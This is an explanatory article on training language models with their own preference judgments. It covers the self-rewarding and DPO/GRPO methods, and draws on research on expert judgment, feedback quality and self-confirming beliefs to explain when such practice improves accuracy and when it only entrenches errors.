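# When self-generated practice improves a language model's judgment and when it entrenches errors

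## How a language model practises on its own judgments

Self-generated preference training trains a language model on its own judgments of which of its outputs are better. A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because each token is drawn at random, the same request usually yields a different answer each time, and some answers are better than others. A developer can sample several answers, have the same model compare them, and then train it to write more like the ones it preferred.

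Most of the interest in the method concerns open-ended tasks, such as writing stories, advice or research plans, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key or program to determine which is best. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Chatterji and colleagues (2025) that put the open-ended share of real use at 56.4%. The traditional solution is to pay people to compare answers, which is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the price of a single preference at about one dollar to more than ten from a person, and less than one cent from a model. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are also cheap, but *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*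 (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reports that they often agree only weakly with human judgment on creative tasks.

The saving is worthwhile only if the model's judgments are good enough to learn from, and open-ended tasks have no answer key to check them against.

Researchers describe the procedure with terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores. The policy is the model that produces outputs, and the judge is the model that scores or compares them. Here the two are often the same model given different instructions. The reward is the number an output receives based on the judge's verdicts. A preference pair is a prompt, two outputs, and a verdict on which output is better.

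### Two update rules

A verdict affects the model only after a rule converts it into a change in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Two such rules are widely used.

Direct preference optimization works on pairs. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single step can do both jobs. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

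$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before the update. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that output. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and increases with its input, so the loss falls as the preferred output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference copy. Each training step works to raise the preferred output's probability and lower the rejected one's, with more force on pairs that the model still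 orders wrongly. In practice, as Lambert notes, both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs.

Group-relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, works on groups. The model writes $G$ outputs to one prompt, each output receives a reward $r_i$, and the rule measures each reward against the mean of the group:

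$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$. Training raises the probability of the output's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from the reference model limit the change. Some versions subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that the standard deviation is small on a prompt where the rewards hardly differ, so dividing by it inflates the update.

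Neither formula has a term for whether a verdict was correct.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the prompt asks for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father, a keen gardener, has died. The model samples four drafts. Draft A has five plain sentences, one about the garden. Draft B is a full page of warm, general remarks on grief. Draft C has two stiff sentences. Draft D is a page of advice on how to cope.

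Four drafts make six pairs, and the same model now judges each pair. It prefers B to A, to C and to D; it prefers A to C and to D; and it prefers D to C. Motwani and colleagues use as reward the share of its comparisons that an output wins, which gives these values:

| Draft | Comparisons won | Win rate | Win rate minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
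| A | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

Group-relative policy optimization uses all four rows. It makes letters like B much more probable, letters like A slightly more probable, and letters like C and D less probable. Direct preference optimization is often run on only the best and worst drafts, here B and C. Before the first step, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then raises the probability of B by half and halves that of C, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.64, and training still pushes in the same direction almost as strongly.

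In the next round, the updated model writes four new drafts, for this prompt or another. A single prompt changes the weights very little, but a real run uses thousands, and the model learns whatever the winning outputs have in common. If warm letters that fill a page won on many prompts, perhaps three of the next four letters will fill a page, and the judge will mostly compare long letters with other long letters. The mean win rate is 0.50 in every round because each comparison produces exactly one win, so a developer cannot tell from this average whether the letters are improving.

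Suppose that bereaved readers would have chosen A over B because of the sentence about the garden. The judge was then right on five of the six pairs, but its mistake on the sixth put B first. The group rule therefore strengthens B three times as much as A. The pair rule trains on the correct verdict that B is better than C, but this still moves the model towards B, the page of general remarks.

The model writes and judges with the same weights, so an update that the developer intends for the letters may also change the next set of verdicts. Later rounds may benefit from better verdicts, but the standard can also drift. Motwani and colleagues keep the judge fixed by using a frozen copy of the initial model. Silva and colleagues observe that most work in this line has focused more on improving the outputs than on improving the judge.

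### Three possible results for the judge

Practice may make the model's verdicts more accurate, which is what developers hope for. More accurate verdicts agree more often with a trusted measure of quality, such as the choices of bereaved readers.

Training a model on its own judgments may make them more consistent and more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose readers prefer A to B, but the judge picks B in seven of ten repetitions. If it picks B in all ten after training, it has become more consistent but is now wrong every time. Developers can easily mistake consistency for accuracy because they can measure consistency without outside information. Lambert's rule of thumb points to the same danger, since it holds that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while a model's preference data have little noise but are biased.

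*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a training procedure in which the reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to it. According to a formula from Rafailov and colleagues, such training aims to multiply each old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescale the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, this means squaring every probability before rescaling. A model that produced one kind of letter 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would move to about 69% and 31%. Researchers call this sharpening because it makes favoured answers more probable without adding information about which are right. The letters improve if the model already favoured the better kind and get worse otherwise.

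Finally, the verdicts may get worse. A judge that once ranked A, the short letter, above D, the page of advice, might now rank D first because it has started to give length more weight than tact.

### The first experiment

The procedure goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023. Later methods have changed much of the procedure, but the paper remains the reference point for the claim that a model can improve its judgment by practising on its own verdicts.

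The team began with 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. The model wrote the judging examples, and the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. The team used supervised training on both sets to produce the first model, M1. A separate, fixed model then supplied new prompts. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5, on criteria such as relevance, coverage and clarity. The team averaged the three scores, paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with its lowest, and dropped ties. Training M1 on the resulting 3,964 pairs with direct preference optimization produced M2. The team repeated these steps with M2 as writer and judge, which gave 6,942 pairs and a third model, M3.

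To test the judge, Yuan and colleagues compared its ordering of answers with human rankings on held-out data. A baseline trained without the judging examples agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs, M1 on 78.7%, M2 on 80.4% and M3 on 81.7%. Most of the rise, 13.6 points, came from training on examples filtered by human rankings, before any self-judged round. The two self-judged rounds together added 3.0 points. The held-out set had only 541 examples, so differences of one or two points may partly be chance. The share of answers with a perfect score that people also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. The wording of the judging instruction mattered far more than either self-judged round. With a different five-point scale, the baseline's agreement was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

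The self-judged rounds contained no new examples of judging, so it is not obvious why agreement rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

The answers seemed to improve more than the verdicts. With GPT-4 as evaluator, the share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Over the same rounds the average answer more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to be rated higher. They also compared answers themselves, blind, on 50 prompts, and their choices agreed in direction with GPT-4's. They called the results preliminary because they had run only three iterations in a single setting, and they expected the gains to level off.

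Mathematics problems with known answers allow a check that open-ended tasks lack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the original procedure on such problems as a baseline. A model with 72 billion parameters averaged 57.1% on six benchmarks after supervised training, 58.7% after one self-judged round, 58.5% after two and 55.8% after three. A smaller model's average fell at first but ended at 53.1%, slightly above its starting 51.9%. Nearly all of the larger model's final drop comes from two short contests, where it amounts to about six problems, so it is safer to conclude that three rounds of self-judging brought no steady gain than that they made the model worse.

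## Which kinds of feedback turn practice into expertise

After decades of practising a judgment, some people become very good at it while others only become more confident. Psychologists attribute much of the difference to whether the task contains reliable patterns to learn and whether the learner gets prompt, clear feedback about what was right. Language models learn differently from people, but a developer can ask the same questions about a model's task before training it.

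### Two conditions for skilled judgment

Research on expert judgment long followed two traditions. Heuristics and biases, the tradition of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, goes back to 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information, yet they were more accurate in almost every case. Naturalistic decision making, the tradition of Gary Klein, grew out of research on chess masters and fire commanders. Fire commanders usually thought of only one option, pictured how it would play out, and went ahead unless they saw a flaw, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two.

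In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein reported that they had spent several years looking for their disagreements and found few. Their traditions had disagreed partly because they judged expertise by different standards. Klein's usually counts people as experts if their own profession regards them as the best, while Kahneman's compares professionals with the best formula that can be built from the same information, which can outperform even an experienced clinician who does better than novices.

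They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment of high validity, which means that cues identifiable in principle have stable relationships with later events or with the results of possible actions. A cue is any observable feature that carries information about the outcome, even if the expert can't name it. People also need enough opportunity to learn these relationships, which takes prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. High validity does not require certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bets win more often, so the player can learn to recognise them.

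Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers studied nurses who could detect a life-threatening infection in a newborn before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. An infected infant soon shows obvious symptoms, so a nurse learns quickly whether a suspicion was right. Fire commanders also have valid early signs to work from, such as signs that a building is about to collapse, and they build up experience over more than a decade.

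Stock pickers lack valid cues. If public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters seem to lack valid cues too. Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political events, and fifteen years later the experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

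They also admit that this result was not obvious when Tetlock began. Validity is easier to see in hindsight, which makes the first condition harder to apply than it sounds. A developer cannot tell from the description of an open-ended task whether features of an output predict how well it will serve its readers, so someone has to measure this.

### Professions with and without expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two literatures disagreed because they had studied different work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists at experts in static subjects, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the lists of professions that came out of Shanteau's review:

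| Experienced people perform well | Experienced people perform poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | Auditors |
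| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges | |

The first column differs from the second in having predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback, and objects that stay the same while the expert examines them. Subject matter is a poor guide to which column an occupation belongs in. Grain inspectors and admissions officers both grade against a standard, but an admissions officer has to predict what a person will do over several years.

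The third column illustrates what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which is skill in some of a profession's tasks and little or none in others. They regard this mixture as the norm. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how a small change in the question can take experts beyond their skill. A financial analyst can estimate what a company's stock is worth, but hardly anyone can reliably predict how its price will change. Similarly, a model that judges condolence letters might catch every grammatical slip and still be unable to tell which letter will comfort the reader, and a single accuracy figure would hide that difference.

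Professionals often cannot sense the limits of their skill. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he was convinced he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet he remained just as confident about each new case. He named this the illusion of validity. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence is very consistent when it is repetitive.

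Good feedback can correct overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. But when meteorologists forecast a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make forecasts daily and find out within a day whether they were right. Astrologers can reason consistently and even eloquently when their predictions have no link to events. A judge model's fluent explanation or high stated confidence is likewise weak evidence that its verdict is right.

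### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Prompt and clear feedback can still mislead. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment kind if people receive timely and accurate feedback on their judgments, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell an example he took from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. An early twentieth-century physician often believed that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them then fell ill, as he had predicted, because he had infected them.

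The physician had plenty of practice and unambiguous feedback, and the patients he suspected regularly developed the disease. Judged only on regularity, speed and clarity, his ward would have seemed a good place to learn. He could have discovered his error only by leaving some suspected patients untouched or by having a colleague with clean hands examine them.

*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth drawing the same distinction between meteorologists and emergency physicians. A meteorologist's forecast does not change the weather, but an emergency physician acts on the diagnosis, so the patient's response reflects the treatment as well as the disease. The physician also rarely learns what happened to the patient later.

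Actions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how the people they hired turned out, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. A manager who hires graduates of a famous university and sees them do well cannot tell whether the rejected candidates would have done equally well. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells out of a product knows that demand exceeded the stock, but not by how much. In experiments by Feiler, Tong and Larrick, people with this kind of one-sided feedback underestimated demand even when they were trained in the principles and paid for accuracy. The same could happen with letters. If a developer sends out only the draft that the judge ranks first and then collects the thanks, every reply concerns a letter the judge already liked.

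Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) generalize the idea by distinguishing the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it. They call an environment kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they do not. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, lists the mismatches they describe: what the learner encounters may be only part of what matters later, include all of that and more, overlap with it partly, or have nothing to do with it.

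This version covers cases where all the feedback is correct. For example, a model might practise on condolence letters to colleagues, get honest verdicts from bereaved colleagues, and then write to bereaved parents. This version also helps developers locate a fault. If the environment is kind, the remaining errors come from the learner, and better training may remove them. Even a perfect learner will go wrong in a wicked environment, so the developer has to change the data.

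### Consistency and accuracy in one equation

The lens model, which developed from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows how much accuracy a judge loses to each kind of fault. It needs a set of cases with known outcomes, for instance 200 letters that bereaved readers have rated. A researcher records the same cues for every letter, such as its length and the number of personal details, and fits two linear formulas. One predicts the readers' ratings from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The lens model equation, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it, is:

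$$r = G \cdot R_e \cdot R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

All five quantities are correlations:

- $r$ is accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the real outcomes. A negative value means that the cases the judge rates higher tend to turn out worse.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them. It measures environment validity as far as a linear formula with these cues can capture it.
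- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula that describes the judge.
- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge weighs the cues much as the environment does.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the judge notices something useful that the researcher did not record.

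Matching is the least familiar of these. Suppose that length and personal detail vary independently across the letters and have the same scale. Readers like detail and dislike length, and they give detail three times as much weight. A judge that favors detail and ignores length then has a $G$ of 0.95, while one that favors length and ignores detail has a $G$ of −0.32.

On a task with $R_e = 0.7$, ignoring the residual term, a judge with $G = 0.9$ and a consistency of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. If its consistency rises to 1, its accuracy rises to 0.63, although it has learned nothing new about what readers want. For a judge with $G = -0.3$, the same rise in consistency lowers accuracy from −0.13 to −0.21. Training that only makes a judge more consistent can therefore raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the sign of $G$, which cannot be determined from the judge's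 verdicts alone.

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula built from a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. As Kahneman and Klein describe the experiment, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whose diagnoses had been settled independently. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician by estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. He then compared the clinicians with their formulas on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate.

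Goldberg fitted the formulas to the clinicians' verdicts without using the true diagnoses. A person's own judgments, without outside feedback, therefore contained enough information to build a formula more accurate than that person. The formula was more accurate because it removed random error, meaning mistakes with no common direction across cases, such as those of a clinician who is tired one day and alert the next. It kept every shared error, meaning a mistake that recurs in the same direction on many cases. For example, if a clinician always overrates one scale, the formula fitted to those verdicts also gives that scale too much weight. Removing random error can raise accuracy only as far as $G \cdot R_e$. Further improvement requires weighing the cues better or finding better ones.

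Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55. Replacing each judge with a formula that weighed the cues as that judge did, but with perfect consistency, would have raised it to 0.64, a useful but modest gain. The gain was smaller where judges had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving them as a list of numbers. Judges of letters or research plans have to find their own cues, so Goldberg's result may overstate how much consistency alone would help them.

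### What practice adds

The same collection includes many experiments in which people practised a judgment over a series of trials, about 100 on average. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 between the first block and the last. But after allowing for starting level and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback, which tells people the correct answer after each judgment, improved performance. Showing people the weights they had been using did not help either. Task information, which tells people how the cues actually relate to the outcome, did help.

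This seems to contradict Kahneman and Klein, who make feedback on outcomes a condition of skill. Both can be true if the number of cases matters. Earlier studies that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with two cues and fails in complex, uncertain ones. When several cues matter and chance affects the result, a single outcome shows little about which cue the learner misjudged. A hundred such outcomes may be too few to learn from, but nurses and commanders may see enough of them over years of work.

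After accounting for differences in the tasks, participants with expertise from outside the laboratory weighed the cues no better than novices did. The experts applied their weights more consistently, but not by enough to raise their overall accuracy.

The number of hours practiced is also a poor guide to expertise. Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers arrived at the common estimate of about 10,000 hours for top performance by finding experts and counting backwards. People with little talent tend to stop early, so the figure describes gifted people who continued. Experience alone also stops producing improvement, they explain, as when someone plays tennis only against beginners. Deliberate practice, a term from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, means working with full attention on a specific task beyond what is already familiar.

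In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled studies of deliberate practice in music, games, sport, education and the professions. They found that practice explained more of the difference between performers in predictable activities than in unpredictable ones, and very little in the professions. Ericsson objected that they had counted many activities without a teacher's guidance or immediate feedback, which in his view do not qualify as deliberate practice. The two sides disagree about how much the right kind of practice can achieve, but neither position supports the idea that more practice of any kind is enough.

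### Where people and models differ

Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn collectively. A medical student starts with the results of thousands of past studies and does not have to rediscover them patient by patient. Training on a vast amount of text gives a language model a similar head start, so it may already know valid cues for a good letter that it has never had feedback on. Practice could then help it use what it knows. But collective knowledge can be wrong for a long time. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and a model that has absorbed a common mistake will repeat it in its judgments.

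Models may also use weak cues better than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed clinicians in 63, did equally well in 65, and did worse in eight. They attribute this to the formulas' ability to detect weak cues and apply them consistently. A model trained on 100,000 real outcomes might learn relationships too weak for a person to notice in a career, but self-generated verdicts do not supply those outcomes.

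The two conditions concern intuition, which is fast and works by recognition. A judge model can also reason deliberately, by writing out an argument before it gives its verdict. Hogarth notes that deliberate reasoning is accurate if the person knows the right rule and applies it correctly, even without past feedback on similar cases. For example, a model can check whether a research plan stays within its budget by adding up the costs, but there is no rule for deciding whether the plan's central idea is promising.

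A model trained on its own preference judgments gets even less corrective feedback than a person in a wicked environment. An emergency physician sees at least some patients recover or decline, and can start to doubt a judgment when the outcome doesn't fit it. In self-generated preference training, the model's verdicts are the only feedback, so nothing happens that could contradict a mistaken one.

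### A checklist for a task

These findings give a developer five things to check before training a model on a task. The right-hand column applies them to the condolence letters, first using feedback from bereaved readers and then using the model's own verdicts.

| Check | What to ask | Replies from bereaved readers | The model's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do observable features of an output predict how well it serves its purpose? | Probably in part; a sample of readers' choices would show how far | The same task, so the same limit applies |
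| Delay | How long after the output does the feedback arrive? | Days or weeks | Seconds |
| Ambiguity | Does the feedback show clearly which output was better? | Often not, since people thank the sender out of politeness | Yes, each comparison names a winner |
| Selection | Does feedback arrive for the rejected outputs too? | Only if the developer also shows readers the drafts that lost | Yes, for every draft in the comparison |
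| Self-production | Could the learner's own judgment or action have caused the feedback? | Partly, if the judge chose which letters to send | Entirely |

Validity comes first because better feedback cannot create it. If nothing in a letter predicts how readers will respond, neither a person nor a model can learn to write a better one. A developer can often fix the other faults, for example by waiting for outcomes, asking readers to choose between two letters, or showing readers some drafts the judge rejected.

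The model's own verdicts involve little delay, ambiguity or selection, so a self-judged training run can look like an ideal place to learn. The typhoid ward could look ideal for similar reasons. But the verdicts don't draw on any reader's response, and a developer who examines only their speed and clarity will not notice this.

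## What people learn when they grade themselves

People seldom practise with only their own judgments as feedback, but psychologists have studied two situations that come close. In some experiments, people see the outcomes of only the options they choose. In others, they see no outcomes and have only their own sense of whether they were right.

### An employer who sees only the people hired

In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth asked how people can stay confident in judgments that have little or no validity. Their example, which they summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), is an employer who sees only how the applicants they hired turn out.

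Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 80 of the applicants would do well. The table compares three rules the employer might use. The useless rule picks people no better than a lottery, and the harmful rule does worse. The last column assumes that the employer trains everyone hired, and that half of those who would have failed without training do well with it.

| Rule | Hired who do well | Rejected who would have done well | Hired who do well after training |
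|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18 of 20 (90%) | 62 of 80 (78%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Useless | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Harmful | 14 of 20 (70%) | 66 of 80 (83%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

With the useless rule, four in five hires do well, and the employer may take this as proof of good judgment about people. With the harmful rule and good training, 85% succeed, which is better than a lottery without training.

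Most of this success comes from the base rate, the share of applicants who would do well anyway. If only 20 of the 100 would do well, the useless rule would yield about four good hires in 20, and the employer would probably begin to doubt it. The selection ratio, the share of applicants the employer accepts, also matters. If a rule is even slightly valid, hiring only the very top scorers raises the success rate among hires and makes the rule look stronger than it is. Training is one treatment effect, in which acting on a judgment helps make it come true.

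Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that generates outcomes from these features of the task and the validity of the judgment. In the model, over a wide range of conditions, people who judge themselves by the outcomes they see become overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way. This result concerns the feedback such tasks produce, and they did not test it on real employers, but they cite memory research that makes it plausible. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, William Estes found that people remember how often something happened rather than how probable it was. An employer may likewise remember 16 good hires without comparing them with the failed hires, let alone with the applicants who never got the job.

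An employer could test the rule by hiring some applicants who fail it, but this can be expensive. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. If good service brings larger tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can read customers. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, he will lose tips by doing so.

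### Experience that leaves a false start in place

Even accurate feedback can fail to correct a mistaken preference. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* gives the example of a woman who bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow. She knows that there are 90 balls in these three colours, but not how many of each, and after every draw she learns only whether she won. If she always bets on green, she wins 39% of the time, more than the one in three she would expect if the colours were equally common. She can eventually work out that about 35 balls are green and 55 are not, but she can't learn how many of the 55 are black. If she assumes an even split, she will estimate 27 or 28 black balls and keep betting on green, although black would win half the time.

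People do sometimes explore enough to correct such a mistake. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave participants a false first impression and then let them gather their own evidence. Participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. The first 16 draws, which they believed a computer was choosing at random, took 12 balls from one bag and four from the other. The same colour made up three-quarters of the balls drawn from each bag, so participants saw it nine times from one bag and three times from the other. The researchers expected them to associate the more common colour with the bag they had seen more often, even though the proportions were equal. Participants could then draw from either bag.

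In an earlier version of the experiment by Harris and colleagues (2020), each draw from a bag won or lost points. When three draws in four won, people had little reason to try the other bag, so they settled early on the one they favoured and kept their false belief to the end. When only one draw in four won, they tried both bags about equally and corrected the belief.

Vanlooy and colleagues then separated gains from losses. In an experiment with 300 people, each ball either won points or had no effect, and the false belief did not last. In a second experiment, each ball either caused a loss or had no effect, and participants' choices and estimates both showed signs of a lasting bias. One possible reason is that people readily credit their own choices when nothing bad happens. The mixed results suggest that an initial false belief can persist under selective feedback but does not have to.

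### Filling in the missing outcomes

An employer who turns away 80 applicants may still form a view of how they would have done. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) studied how people store such cases and make decisions after learning from selective, biased feedback. Nearly all models of learning had assumed that feedback was complete and representative. Contrary to a common worry, selective feedback did not impair people's performance. Even in a simple decision task, people used their general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, rather than only recording the outcomes they had seen.

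Constructivist coding is the idea that when people aren't told the outcome, they fill in the one they expected. Henriksson and colleagues (2010) also concluded that people do this.

The habit can be harmless or even useful. Suppose the employer has an excellent rule, so that 18 of the 20 people hired do well and only eight of the 80 rejected would have. The true share of good applicants is then 26%. An employer who counts only the people hired will estimate 90%. An employer who assumes that everyone rejected would have failed will estimate 18%, which is much closer, and will be right about 72 of the 80 people rejected.

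The same habit does serious damage with the useless rule from the table, where 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done well. The employer wrongly assumes that those 64 would have failed, and so remembers 16 successes among 20 hires and none among 80 rejections, which makes the rule look excellent. The imagined failures come from the same belief that led the employer to reject those applicants, so they can only confirm it.

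In *Living and Learning*, Elwin (2013) returned to recruitment with two experiments. She argues that people's beliefs respond to the experiences in their sample, but that people cannot adjust for how the sample was selected, even when their own decisions selected it. If so, the participants in the 2007 work probably did not correct for the missing cases. They more likely did well because they knew the task well enough for most of their guesses about those cases to be right.

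A model that judges all its own drafts resembles the employer who fills in every blank.

### Confidence in place of feedback

People can also improve at a task without ever being told whether they were right, though *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (2024) notes that explicit feedback speeds up learning. This may be because people use their own confidence in place of feedback. Feeling certain would then act as a small reward, much as some training procedures reward a model for answers to which it already assigns high probability.

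Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, tested this with a difficult visual task. A striped patch, tilted 20 degrees to either side of a reference line, appeared for a tenth of a second against visual noise. The 29 participants, all women, rated their confidence and then reported the direction of the tilt. Nobody ever told them whether they were right. The researchers measured how much contrast each woman needed to answer correctly about 80% of the time, so a lower figure meant better performance.

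During the training session, the contrast participants needed fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. Tests before and after training showed a clear improvement for the reference line they had practised with, vertical or horizontal, and none for the other. A general gain, such as getting used to the equipment, would have helped with both. Some of the improvement remained ten weeks later.

In this task, participants did little better than guessing when they felt least sure, and their accuracy rose steadily with their confidence. Guggenmos and colleagues proposed that the brain compares present confidence with a running average of past confidence, then strengthens the connections that produced a perception if confidence is above that average and weakens them if it is below. Because confident perceptions were more often correct, such learning would tend to strengthen the right connections.

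Brain scans gave the proposal some support. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to rewards such as money, rose when confidence exceeded its recent average. Participants with a stronger response on the left side tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation on the right side was 0.27, which could easily be chance in a group this small. People learned without feedback, but the experiment does not establish that confidence was the cause, because the researchers did not manipulate it. Seeing many striped patches may have produced some of the gain.

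Six years later, members of the same team tried the idea on a task where people had less to base their confidence on. In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) asked 64 people to learn how much money various symbols were worth. In each of 11 blocks, participants saw five new symbols, repeatedly chose between two of them, and rated their confidence. At first, a scratch card showed what each choice had earned. The card then stayed covered for 5 to 15 choices, although participants knew they would receive the money at the end. After that, the card showed the earnings again.

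People learned with feedback, making the better choice 63% of the time in the opening phase and 77% in the final one. While the cards stayed covered, their accuracy did not change, but their confidence kept rising. Their choices between the same pair also tended to become more consistent, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance.

Ptasczynski and colleagues explain the rise in confidence with a rule for how a person updates the value $v$ of a symbol after choosing it without seeing the result:

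$$v \leftarrow v + \gamma\,(c - \bar{c})$$

Here $c$ is the person's confidence in the choice, $\bar{c}$ is the running average of earlier confidence, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly confidence affects value. Suppose $\gamma$ is 8 and average confidence is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who values a symbol at 25 and chooses it with confidence 0.7 will then value it at 26.6. The higher value makes the person more confident the next time they choose that symbol, which can raise its value again. The rule doesn't use the symbol's actual payoff, so it strengthens a mistaken preference as readily as a correct one.

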